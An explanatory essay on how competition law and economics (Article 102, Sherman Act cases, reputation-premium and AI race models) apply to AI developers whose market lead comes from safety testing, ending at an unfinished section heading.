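# Competition policy toward AI developers whose market lead comes from safety investment

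## What competition law asks of a leading AI developer

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and, in some places, to their customers. A firm may grow very large by winning buyers with a better product, and the competitors that lose those buyers have no claim against it. A firm risks breaking the law when it uses lasting power over a market to shut others out, or when it agrees with competitors not to compete.

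A developer of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may pull ahead because it tests its models more carefully than its rivals and buyers trust them more, or because it tested less and released sooner. From outside, the two cases can look much the same, with rising sales, a strong model and competitors some months behind. Competition policy has to settle whether a lead won through careful testing should stand, whether the resulting profits are a fair and useful reward, and how an authority could distinguish such a lead from one won through haste. Few writers have addressed these questions directly. Most of the relevant law and economics concerns innovation or product quality in general, and its arguments may not apply to safety.

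### Two kinds of safety and two developers

Safety investment means the money, computing power and staff that a developer devotes to making its systems less likely to cause harm, and any delay it accepts for that purpose. Delay counts because a finished model held back for another ten weeks of tests earns nothing in those weeks, and a rival may release its own model in the meantime.

Whether customers will pay for safety work depends largely on whom it protects. A bank that uses a model to answer account queries wants one that does not invent balances or reveal one client's details to another, and it may well pay extra for this kind of safety, which is safety for buyers. Safety for outsiders protects people who are not customers. For example, a developer might spend months making sure that its model refuses to help an intruder break into a water company's network. The households that the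 company supplies benefit, but the developer's own customers notice nothing, except perhaps a few more refusals, and have little reason to pay for the work.

Two hypothetical companies, Developer A and Developer B, begin the year with equally capable models. A spends heavily on testing, and hospitals and banks choose it for that reason. B skips ten weeks of testing that accepted practice called for and releases first. Both now have a market lead, meaning an advantage over rivals in sales, capability or release date. B may have broken a promise or a safety rule. On these facts alone, though, neither company has broken competition law, for reasons that depend on the concept of dominance.

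### Markets and dominance

A firm is dominant only in a particular market, so a competition authority normally begins by defining that market. In the usual test, an economist supposes a small but lasting price rise, commonly of 5 to 10 per cent, and works out whether enough buyers would switch to other products to make the rise unprofitable. If they would, those products belong in the market too. The test gives the wrong answer when the firm already charges a monopoly price, because buyers will then turn to poor substitutes after any further rise, which makes the market look wider than it is. Competition lawyers call this error the cellophane fallacy.

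The definition of the AI market is unsettled. The market might include every general-purpose model, only the few at the frontier, or only those a hospital could responsibly use. A's share could be modest under the broadest definition and overwhelming under the narrowest.

Once the market is defined, the next step is to assess the firm's power within it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which explain how the EU's main competition enforcer interprets the treaty rule on dominant firms, describe dominance as the power to act to an appreciable extent independently of competitors, customers and consumers. A firm is either dominant or not, but market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level or quality below it, comes in degrees, and a firm can have a fair amount of it without being dominant.

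Assessments of dominance usually start with market share. A share of 50 per cent or more over a sustained period is enough on its own to establish dominance, barring exceptional circumstances. Below 40 per cent, the Commission considers dominance generally unlikely, with exceptions where customers depend on the firm or its competitors face serious capacity limits. The second exception could matter in an industry short of computing power, because a rival with a good model but no chips to run it on cannot take many customers away. The Commission accepts that a high share may be short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, which makes it weaker evidence of dominance, but a high share that lasts is good evidence even in those markets.

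### The American test

In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to "monopolize" any part of trade. Under the Supreme Court's test in United States v. Grinnell Corp. (1966), a firm must have monopoly power, roughly what Europeans call dominance, in the relevant market. It must also have acquired or maintained that power wilfully, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

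The facts of the Grinnell case fit a safety leader surprisingly well. Grinnell controlled three companies that ran burglar and fire alarms from central stations staffed around the clock. Together they had over 87 per cent of the national business in insurer-accredited stations. The companies argued that the market was wider, since watchmen, local alarm bells and direct lines to the police also protect property. The Court disagreed and used accreditation, a quality standard, to define the market. Customers of accredited stations got larger cuts in their insurance premiums, insurers often made accreditation a condition of cover, and for many customers no other service was adequate.

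The more a developer's safety work sets it apart, the easier it becomes to show that it has monopoly power. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Developer A takes 25 per cent of all spending on AI models and 80 per cent of hospitals' spending on them. If a hospital would move to another developer after a modest price rise, A is one competitor among several. But if the hospital's insurer insists on testing that only A has done, the hospital cannot move, and a court that followed Grinnell, a ruling about alarm companies, could define the market as tested models for hospitals. A court might reject the comparison between alarm services and software, but the same reasoning about substitution applies to both.

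Monopoly power alone would not make A liable, provided A won the hospitals through its testing. Grinnell's companies lost because they had built their position by dividing territories and services among themselves under agreements dating from 1906 and 1907, buying some thirty competing businesses, and cutting rates where they met competition while raising them in cities where they had none. The Court found the wilfulness so plain that it did not have to decide how far "superior product", the phrase a safety leader would rely on, extends.

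The word "maintained" means the law also covers how a company keeps its monopoly. Grinnell's largest company required five-year contracts and kept ownership of the equipment on customers' premises, and the Court regarded both practices as substantial barriers to competition. A developer that won hospital customers through careful testing could still face liability for keeping them with long exclusive contracts.

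### Article 102 and the ban on unfair prices

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abuse of a dominant position. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, the Commission's Guidelines of 3 September 2026 are its first on exclusionary abuses; they replaced a 2009 statement of enforcement priorities. The Guidelines do not bind EU or national courts, though national judges may use them for guidance.

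The European Commission describes an assessment of up to three steps. The authority first establishes whether the firm is dominant. It then examines whether the firm's conduct distorts competition, which generally means that the conduct departs from "competition on the merits" and is capable of keeping rivals out. Finally, it may consider whether the firm has an objective justification, meaning a legitimate and proportionate reason for its conduct. A developer would plead safety as a defence at this third step.

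Being dominant is lawful, and so is becoming dominant through skill. A dominant firm may offer better quality even if weaker rivals leave the market as a result. But it has a special responsibility not to distort competition, and an authority can find an abuse without proving that the firm intended one.

Safety for buyers clearly counts as quality for this purpose, at least in part. The Commission's definition of quality includes the security and privacy protection that a product offers, which covers a bank's need to prevent leaks. It is less clear whether safety for outsiders counts. The definition also includes sustainability, and much of the benefit of sustainability goes to people who never buy the product, so one could argue that protecting outsiders from a model is quality too. That argument extends the text, which does not mention AI safety.

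Article 102 also goes further than the American rule in a way that directly affects a leader's profits. The first abuse it lists is imposing unfair purchase or selling prices (EUR-Lex, *Article 102*, 2016). Lawyers call this abuse exploitative because it harms customers directly, whether or not it also harms rivals. *Exploitative Abuses*, by Monti and de Streel, defines exploitative abuse as a dominant firm's use of its superior position to extract benefits that it would not otherwise receive, and discusses excessive pricing as one of several forms. The EU's Court of Justice set out the classic test for excessive pricing in *United Brands* (1978). An authority compares price with cost and, if the gap is excessive, asks whether the price is unfair in itself or in comparison with competing products.

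Section 2 of the Sherman Act has no counterpart to the European rule against excessive pricing. Under Grinnell, the offence is gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means, and charging a high price is not one of them. If Developer A became dominant and doubled its charges to hospitals, without any exclusionary conduct, there would be no monopolisation case against it in the United States, but a European authority could open a case over the price. Developer A would presumably answer that testing is part of its costs and that its prices should not be compared with those of an untested model.

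### The market at the end of 2026

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay by a philosopher and a law professor, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the developers at the frontier of general-purpose AI. The makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are just behind; the essay names Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen.

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of the year, alongside a net loss of $80.7 billion. The business is healthier than that loss suggests. By June the company had an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, but $113.2 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm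 Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $1 billion on sales of $11.6 billion. Revenue then kept growing. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) cites the company's filing for a run rate of $81 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

The evidence for OpenAI's figures is weaker. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September 2026 that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A comparable number for Google is hard to extract because Google sells its models partly inside search, office software and cloud services.

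Taken at face value, those two figures give Anthropic about 54 per cent of the two companies' combined revenue. This does not establish a market share above the Commission's 50 per cent line, because the figures have different dates, one comes from an anonymous source, and the total leaves out every other supplier. The figures do show how quickly positions change. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and Goldstein and Salib give OpenAI's expected revenue for that full year as more than $13 billion. Anthropic seems to have gone from a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue to matching or passing it in under eighteen months.

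The lead in capability has been no steadier. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two to three years, and that open models have consistently matched the frontier models of about six months earlier. Their evidence runs to March 2026 and rests on public benchmarks, which are better at measuring what a model can do than whether a hospital would trust it.

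Despite its size, Anthropic still depends on other companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, and that the same three companies resell its models. Google is therefore a supplier and a distributor, as well as a direct competitor. A developer in that position can hardly act independently of others, though the arrangement may also make it harder for a newcomer without such partners to compete.

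### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Today's competition between AI developers would matter less if the economics of AI pushed the market towards a single supplier anyway. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing total output Q, this means that C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) when Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂.

A simple cost comparison shows why AI looks like a candidate for natural monopoly. Suppose training a model costs a fixed sum F and each answer costs c. One firm supplying all Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms sharing the market spend 2F + cQ, because each must train its own model. Duplicating the training wastes F, and the waste grows as training becomes more expensive.

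In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly for this reason, and that first-mover advantage and the scarcity of data, chips and skilled people reinforce the tendency. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman added that more users generate more data, which makes a better model, which attracts more users. They favour early intervention, with options including utility-style regulation and a publicly provided alternative.

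Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost, F, is small relative to the revenue it makes possible. They roughly estimate that $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. A second developer would then add about a sixth to the industry's total cost, and customers might willingly accept that in exchange for a choice of supplier. But these figures describe the GPT-5 generation of 2025, and training budgets may have grown faster than sales since then. Anthropic's $269 billion of commitments don't show whether this has happened, because that computing power is used both to train models and to run them for customers.

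Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that followers can come close to a leader's capability for much less money. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. On that estimate, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $590 million to match six months later, a useful saving but not enough by itself to make catching up easy. The argument also relies on capability rising slowly with computing power, so that a developer that spends far less ends up only somewhat behind. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI over $100 million. Critics object that the DeepSeek figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that anyone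 can now repeat the run.

Goldstein and Salib argue that a large user base gives developers little data advantage, because they now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. The European Commission is more concerned, and its Guidelines single out AI development as a field where large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them are crucial, so advantages in these may keep newcomers out. The two positions overlap less than they seem to, since Goldstein and Salib are writing about data from users and treat the market for computing power separately.

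Much of the disagreement is about how to define the market. Vipra and Korinek also expect intense competition behind the frontier, but the two sides differ on whether a model as good as last spring's best is an acceptable substitute for this autumn's. It surely is for drafting letters, but it may not be for a bank that uses the newest tools to defend its network against attackers. The follower argument is about capability, and it does not show that rivals can copy A's testing record, or the trust of its hospitals, within six months. The evidence of 2026 favors Goldstein and Salib's view of the general market, though a narrow market for the safest models remains possible. They also argue that even a real AI monopoly would not call for intervention for now, because the prospect of profit rewards innovation.

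### A short lead is not dominance

Neither the Commission's chapter on dominance nor Goldstein and Salib's essay cites a ruling that any firm is dominant in AI models. That is only weak evidence that no such ruling exists, since neither work was meant to cover the decisions of every national authority. Google, the developer of Gemini, has lost a dominance case in the EU over its search engine, but a dominance finding applies only to a particular market, so an authority would have to prove dominance in models separately. The search finding could still help it do so, because the Commission considers entry particularly difficult where a firm already dominates linked markets.

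Losses would not protect a developer from a finding of dominance, because a firm can be dominant while losing money. A short lead would protect it better, because the Commission usually measures market shares over a full year. Developer B's ten-week head start is less than a fifth of a year, and well under the six months or so that open models have needed to catch up.

An early lead can become difficult to overturn. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Developers that sign customers early may therefore gain a great deal from them later. The figure does not show that those customers are captive, since they could also be spending much more with other developers. To find that they are captive, a competition authority would need evidence that they could not readily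 leave.

As long as B is not dominant, Article 102 does not cover its decision to skip the tests, however reckless. Safety regulators and liability courts would have to deal with it. Article 102 could apply if B later became dominant and kept cutting corners, because the Commission treats it as a strong indication of unfair competition when a dominant firm breaks other laws and thereby worsens quality, choice or another parameter on which firms compete. Even then, B could not be punished under Article 102 for shortcuts it took before it became dominant. American law also considers how a firm acquired its monopoly power, so a plaintiff there could bring up the ten weeks. The plaintiff would have to persuade a court that releasing an undertested model excludes rivals rather than merely beating them to market.

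## The case for letting a safety leader keep its profits

One reason to let Developer A keep its profits is that it pays for careful testing of its models long before it knows whether anyone will reward it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the extra testing costs $200 million, including sales lost through a later release, and that A thinks the testing has an even chance of winning it hospital customers. If it doesn't win them, A loses the $200 million. The testing is therefore worth its cost only if A expects success to bring more than $400 million in extra profit.

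Averaged over both outcomes, that $400 million only repays the outlay. After a success, it looks like monopoly profit, meaning profit above what A would earn under effective competition. An authority that examines only the developers whose safety work succeeded will overestimate the return on such work.

Rivals can take the return away by copying. If the hospitals mainly value a set of tests that another developer can reproduce in a month, A has paid for something that everyone can soon offer. Regulators can take the return away too. Suppose an authority capped A's hospital prices so that success brought in only $300 million. The expected return would fall to $150 million, and a developer that cared only about money would skip the tests. The cap would do no visible harm at first, because A would already have finished testing and the hospitals would pay less for the same model. The harm would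 come with the next model, when developers would remember the cap and have less reason to pay for tests. The U.S. Department of Justice published testimony on section 2 of the Sherman Act in which a witness made the same point about telephone networks. The witness argued that companies make such costly and risky investments only when they can reasonably expect a return, and that the law must therefore be predictable and must not unduly limit that return.

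### The Supreme Court's version

American judges usually take the argument from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as Trinko. A 1996 statute required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York State, to let competitors use parts of its network. In late 1999 the competitors complained that many of their orders were unfilled, and regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T then sued Verizon for monopolisation, claiming that it had neglected rivals' orders so that customers would not switch.

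The Court threw out the claim. Justice Scalia, writing for six of the nine justices, said that holding monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful and also "an important element of the free-market system". He reasoned that the chance to charge such prices, "at least for a short period", attracts talented businesspeople and leads them to take the risks that produce innovation and growth. To protect that incentive, the Court kept Grinnell's requirement of improper conduct. The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that AT&T, not its customer, was the right party to bring the suit.

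Scalia also worried that forcing a firm to share the source of its advantage may discourage investment by the firm and by its rivals, who can wait to use what someone else has built. He objected that forced sharing requires judges to act as planners, setting its price and terms. He also warned that a court that mistakes hard competition for exclusion will deter the behaviour that antitrust law exists to protect.

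This reasoning would help Developer A if a competitor asked a court for access to A's library of safety tests. Verizon had never offered the disputed parts of its network to the public, and A's internal tests are not for sale either. A would be more exposed if it had sold the tests to other developers for years and then stopped. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that ended a long-standing joint ticket with a smaller neighbour, though in *Trinko* it placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability. Unlike sharing telephone lines, sharing safety tests could benefit people who aren't customers, because if A's rivals used its tests, even people who buy from none of them would be safer. The Court had no reason to consider such a benefit in *Trinko*, but a judge deciding whether to make A share its tests would have to weigh it against the loss of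 A's incentive to develop them.

Lawyers disagree about how far Trinko reaches. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) describes a broad reading, under which courts should defer to a monopolist's choice of trading partners because its pursuit of short-term monopoly profit drives prosperity. Schoen, in a note for the *New York University Law Review*, would apply the case only to one-sided refusals to deal that the court can compare with the firm's earlier dealings or its dealings with others. A's prices are safe under either reading, but the dispute affects what else A may do to protect them.

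In Trinko, the U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the fact that telephone regulators were already policing competition and had punished Verizon. It said that antitrust enforcement adds little in those circumstances, but that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks where no regulator polices competition. A safety agency that inspected A's models would not be policing competition. The Court also asserted, without evidence, that monopoly profit produces innovation, which economists have argued about since the 1940s.

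### Schumpeter, Arrow and the inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter made the classic argument for large, profitable firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought price competition between makers of the same product mattered less than competition from new products and methods, which can destroy an established firm. He called this process creative destruction. People who fund long, uncertain projects need some confidence that imitators will not take the proceeds at once. Some protection from competition can therefore speed up progress, just as, he wrote, cars go faster because they have brakes.

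The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, applied this view to AI in April 2025. Its *Antitrust and AI*, a summary of testimony to a congressional subcommittee, presents AI as the latest round of creative destruction and calls heavy-handed antitrust enforcement premature. It cites investment by established firms, including the $75 billion that Google and the $100 billion that Amazon planned to spend in 2025, mostly on AI and cloud infrastructure. These figures are evidence that large firms with high profits invest heavily, but not that they would invest less if their profits were smaller. The testimony is about innovation and makes no claim about safety.

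Kenneth Arrow gave the standard reply in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. A monopolist already profits from its existing product, so part of what it earns from a new one only replaces that profit. Say the old product earns $3 billion a year and the new one would earn $5 billion. The monopolist gains $2 billion a year by innovating, while a newcomer with no existing product gains the full $5 billion. If developing the product costs the equivalent of $4 billion a year, the newcomer goes ahead and the monopolist does not. Arrow assumed that no competitor could enter the monopolist's market. If a newcomer would otherwise launch the product, the monopolist risks losing its old profit too, and may then have the stronger reason to invest.

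Arrow's argument applies to only some safety investment. A new technique for making models refuse dangerous requests is an innovation, and a dominant developer whose hospital customers will stay anyway gains little from it. But repeating known tests on every release protects the profit the developer already has, so a firm with more to lose has more reason to do it.

Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt looked for the balance between Schumpeter and Arrow in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They followed 311 firms listed on the London stock market, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, counting industries with thin margins as highly competitive. As competition increased, patenting first rose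 and then fell, tracing an upside-down U.

Their explanation depends on how closely matched the firms in an industry are. Closely matched firms innovate to escape competition, since a lead would free them from a price war. A firm that has fallen behind expects little profit from catching up if it would then face fierce competition. The first effect is stronger than the second when competition is weak, and weaker when competition is intense. Low innovation might also cause low margins, rather than the reverse, so the economists used outside changes in competition, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, to isolate competition's effect on innovation.

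The curve has not appeared in every study. When Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis on American manufacturers in 2013, he found somewhat less innovation where competition was stronger. Patents are also a poor measure of how much care a developer takes. A developer that holds back a finished model for ten more weeks of tests may make its customers much safer without producing anything to patent, so even a firm result about patents would not show how competition affects that decision.

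### Market power in AI

Goldstein and Salib, who doubt that AI is a natural monopoly, also defend moderate market power in the industry. They say that innovation peaks at a "sweet spot" where firms face enough competition to keep innovating but not so much that they cannot profit from an advance. They suggest that today's concentration may be near that point. If the few firms at the frontier earn unusually high profits, these reward the last advance. Followers then compete the profits away, which gives the leaders a reason to make the next advance.

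Goldstein and Salib cite falling prices as part of their evidence that competition is still strong. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. They particularly oppose utility-style regulation, in which the government lets one firm dominate and sets its price and quality. Even leading experts disagree about which approach to AI will work, and Goldstein and Salib argue that the only way to find out is to let many companies place large bets, most of which will fail.

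The essay does not measure where AI lies on any such curve, so the suggestion that concentration is near its best level is a conjecture. The essay also credits the curve's turning point to the growth model that Aghion and Howitt published in the early 1990s, but in that model more market power means more innovation. The turning point comes from later work, in 2005.

More importantly for a safety leader, Goldstein and Salib are writing about innovation. In a footnote they sympathize with the worry that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but set it aside as a separate question from market power. Elsewhere they call on governments to regulate the dangers of AI with tools other than antimonopoly law. Developer A could cite them against a price cap that would slow the development of better models, but not to support the claim that its profits make it careful.

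Their account of followers even poses a problem for that claim. A follower that matches A's capability in six months and charges less is good for innovation, because it forces A to build something better. But if the follower skipped the tests A ran and hospitals cannot tell the difference, A loses the margin that paid for those tests. The argument about safety works only if high profit does something besides fund the next model.

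### A seller with something to lose

Two economic models from around 1980 deal with products whose quality buyers cannot check before they pay. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that the prospect of later sales keeps a seller honest when no court or regulator enforces its promises, provided that those sales are profitable enough. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than other workmen of equal skill because customers trust them with precious metals.

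Klein and Leffler assumed that managers care only about money and that buyers tell one another everything, so a seller caught cheating once never sells a high-quality product again. Even then, if competition has driven the price down to the cost of careful production, the seller earns nothing on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up. It makes more money by cutting quality, keeping the savings and leaving the market. Buyers who understand this will refuse to pay for promised quality at that price. To get quality, they have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

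Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that preceded his better-known article of 1983, reduced the premium to a formula. Applied to safety, it needs five quantities:

- p is the price of one unit;
- c is the cost of a unit with care;
- k is the lower cost of a unit without care;
- r is the interest rate per period;
- d is the chance per period that buyers discover carelessness, after which they stop buying.

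A seller that skips care for one period saves c − k. If it stays careful, it earns p − c in every later period, and an endless income of that size, starting next period, is worth (p − c)/r today. Carelessness destroys that income with probability d. The seller therefore stays careful only if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

d(p − c)/r ≥ c − k

Multiplying both sides by r/d and adding c gives the lowest price that keeps the seller careful:

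p = c + (r/d)(c − k)

Suppose a product costs 10 to make carefully and 6 to make carelessly, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If buyers always discover carelessness (d = 1), the price must be at least 10.40 to remove the gain from cheating. At that price, a seller who cheats saves 4 but loses a profit of 0.40 per period, which is also worth 4 at 10 per cent interest. If buyers discover carelessness only one time in five (d = 0.2), the price must be at least 12. The seller then earns a profit of 2 per period, which is worth 20, and a one-in-five chance of losing it is an expected loss of 4.

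| Chance of discovery per period | Lowest price that keeps the seller careful | Premium over careful cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 10.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 18.00 | 8.00 |
| 1% | 50.00 | 40.00 |

This is a stronger defence of A's margin than the one in *Trinko*. On the Court's account, profit repays risks a firm has already taken. In the reputation models, profit also affects what the firm does next, so taking it away can make an existing product worse. Suppose a European authority, applying the rule against excessive prices, held A to a price of 11 when the chance of discovery was one in five. A's future income would be worth 10, so skipping the tests would save it 4 and carry an expected loss of only 2. The *United Brands* test starts by comparing price with production cost, which would not reveal this incentive. Shapiro warns that if an analyst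 leaves reputation out of a firm's assets, its rate of return will look too high, and the firm will appear to have market power that it may not possess.

### A premium without a monopoly

The same models give no reason to protect A from other careful developers. In Shapiro's model, every seller faces perfect competition, and any firm can enter by building a reputation. A newcomer must at first sell a careful product at the careless price because nobody trusts it yet. With the numbers above and immediate discovery, it loses 4 in the first period and then earns 0.40 in every later period. Those later earnings have a present value of 4, so the newcomer earns no more than a normal return over its life.

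Klein and Leffler reach a similar result with a different argument. The premium attracts new firms, but they cannot win customers by undercutting it, since buyers distrust a price that leaves the seller with little to lose by cutting quality. The firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if buyers leave, such as a brand, a prominent sign or costly advertising. That spending absorbs the profit and acts as collateral for the promise of quality. Price can therefore stay above production cost even when several firms compete. This gives A a good argument against an authority that treats its margin as proof of wrongdoing, but it does little to justify long exclusive contracts that keep a second careful developer out of hospitals.

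Klein and Leffler found that the mechanism fails when a cheating seller can expand its output enormously at little extra cost, because one dishonest period then brings in more than years of honest trade. Their example is money, which governments usually supply because it costs almost nothing to print. A trained model also costs very little to copy, but running it for customers takes scarce computing power, which limits how far a careless developer could expand before anyone noticed. A firm that expects demand to rise also has more future profit at stake, so it needs a smaller premium now.

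Neither work tests the theory systematically. The closest Klein and Leffler come is a comparison of aspirin sales, in which unbranded products had 7 per cent of the ordinary market but only 1 per cent of the market for children's aspirin. They take this as a sign that people pay more for assurance when a bad product would do more harm. Two market shares are weak evidence for a general theory, and parents may have had other reasons for choosing a familiar brand.

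### Detection as a substitute for profit

The less likely a shortcut is to be discovered, the more profit a seller needs. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after buying the product, and this applies to AI. A bank will soon notice if a model invents account balances, but it may use a model for years without learning that an intruder could make the model reveal clients' details. If a shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered in any period, then under the formula, a product that costs 10 must sell for 50, and no developer could count on customers paying that.

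Delay in discovering faults has a similar effect. If a fault always comes to light, but only after three periods, the lowest safe price in the example rises from 10.40 to about 11.32. Frequent purchases don't solve the problem on their own. Many AI customers pay monthly, so a developer's reputation is at stake every month, but the chance of discovering a rare fault in any one month is small. How quickly faults emerge, relative to how heavily the developer discounts the future, matters more than how often customers pay.

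By the same formula, an outside evaluator that raised the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two would cut the necessary premium from 2.00 to 0.80. Hospitals would then pay less for the same level of care, provided the evaluator cost less than the 1.20 saved on each unit. A minimum standard would also lower the premium, by limiting how much a careless seller can save. If the law required enough testing to raise a careless seller's cost from 6 to 8, the premium at a one-in-five chance of discovery would fall from 2.00 to 1.00. Shapiro shows that such standards benefit buyers who want high quality and hurt those who would have preferred a cheaper, lower-quality product.

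Manufacturers already choose between the two methods when they buy parts. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) contrast an American system of competitive bidding among many suppliers, large orders and inspection on delivery with a Japanese system of few suppliers, long relationships, small orders and no inspection. The practices within each system depend on one another. A buyer that inspects can let suppliers compete hard on price because it can reject a bad delivery, while a buyer that doesn't inspect needs suppliers to have a relationship they want to keep. By analogy, the case for tolerating A's high margin is strongest where nobody can inspect its safety work, and it weakens as inspection improves.

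The premium is also not necessarily the cheapest way to secure care. In a survey of research on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce, MacLeod concludes that the repeat-purchase mechanism is generally not the most efficient arrangement, and that performance pay or better law can often increase total output. Klein and Leffler thought that outside enforcement would often cost less where a third party can specify and measure quality cheaply. The safety of an AI model is difficult to measure cheaply, so for now it may have to depend more on the premium than, say, the strength of a steel bolt would.

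### Safety that buyers do not notice

In both models, the seller's only punishment is losing customers. This works for the safety of buyers, since a hospital harmed by A's carelessness can take its business elsewhere. It works badly for the safety of outsiders, because households that lose their water when an intruder uses a carelessly tested model have no purchases to withdraw.

The formula can show how much this matters, though neither Shapiro nor Klein and Leffler applied it to outsiders. Let s be the share of future profit that a developer loses if its carelessness is discovered. The lowest safe price becomes p = c + r(c − k)/(ds). If carelessness is always discovered but the developer then loses only 5 per cent of its future profit, the price must be 18, the same as if it would lose all of that profit but had only a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. If buyers who learn of the harm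 keep buying as before, s is zero and no price is high enough, however good detection is.

In practice s will usually be somewhat above zero. Some customers would leave a developer whose model had helped to cut off a town's water, whether from conscience or from fear that they would be next. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with many products has more at stake if buyers punish the whole range, which would apply more to Google than to a company that sells only models. But when buyers can't tell which producer made a faulty item, they lose trust in the whole industry, and each firm has less reason to take care. An attack that investigators can't trace to a particular model would have the same effect.

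The law can penalize a developer for endangering outsiders even when the market does not. A developer that saves 4 by being careless, with a one-in-five chance of discovery, would stay careful without any premium if discovery led to a penalty worth more than 20. The penalty works whether or not customers care, as long as the developer can pay it. Klein and Leffler mention that regulators may need a bond that the firm would forfeit, or a stream of profit that it would lose, to make their rules effective. Monopoly profit could thus support safety for outsiders indirectly, by giving the developer money to pay a fine. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the market rewards such safety, and it depends on someone imposing the fine.

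The premium also goes to any seller that buyers believe is careful. Developer B, which skipped ten weeks of testing, collects it until somebody finds out, and earns more per unit than A because its costs are lower. An authority that left all high margins alone would protect B's margins as well as A's.

### How long the reward should last

Trinko refers to "a short period" without saying how short. The repayment argument suggests a way to calculate it. If A needs $400 million from a successful round of testing and earns an extra $100 million a quarter, it has what it needs after a year, ignoring interest. A would have run the tests even without the profit it earns after that. An authority would rarely know these figures, least of all the chance of failure that A perceived when it started. Legislatures avoid this calculation for patents by setting a fixed term, but competition law has no such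 term. Extra years of profit also do harm, because a larger prize gives every developer a stronger reason to hurry.

The reputation argument, by contrast, implies that the premium can never stop, because a seller needs future profit for as long as buyers want it to be careful. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, the firm will cut quality in that final period, whatever the premium, because it has no future profit to lose. Buyers foresee this and pay only for minimum quality in that period. The firm then has no future premium to protect in the period before, so it would cut quality then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this.

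A promise to tolerate A's margin for exactly five years would satisfy the first argument but could defeat the second. If A expected the authority to force its price down to cost in year six, it would have little financial reason to keep testing in year five. A would stay careful if the later price still included a large enough premium, which can be smaller when detection is good. To end the reward while keeping A careful, the authority would have to improve detection before lowering the price.

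## The case for fewer developers with longer leads

A market lead gives a developer time as well as profit. If Developer A is a year ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend ten weeks testing a finished model and still release first, whereas with a three-week lead it would fall behind. Concentration itself may therefore make AI development safer, because a developer with few rivals, all of them far behind, can slow down without losing its lead. This would be a stronger defence of A's position than the argument about rewards.

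The case for fewer developers with longer leads comes from race models, mathematical models in which developers competing to finish first choose between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) introduced the idea with a model of several teams racing to build the first AI. Because that AI would be very powerful, each team has a reason to finish first, even if it must skimp on precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

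*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger can grow when more teams join or when teams are more hostile to one another, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Between Developers A and B, B wins if skipping ten weeks helps more than having better engineers, but a skilled team can be careful and still come first if skill decides the race.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

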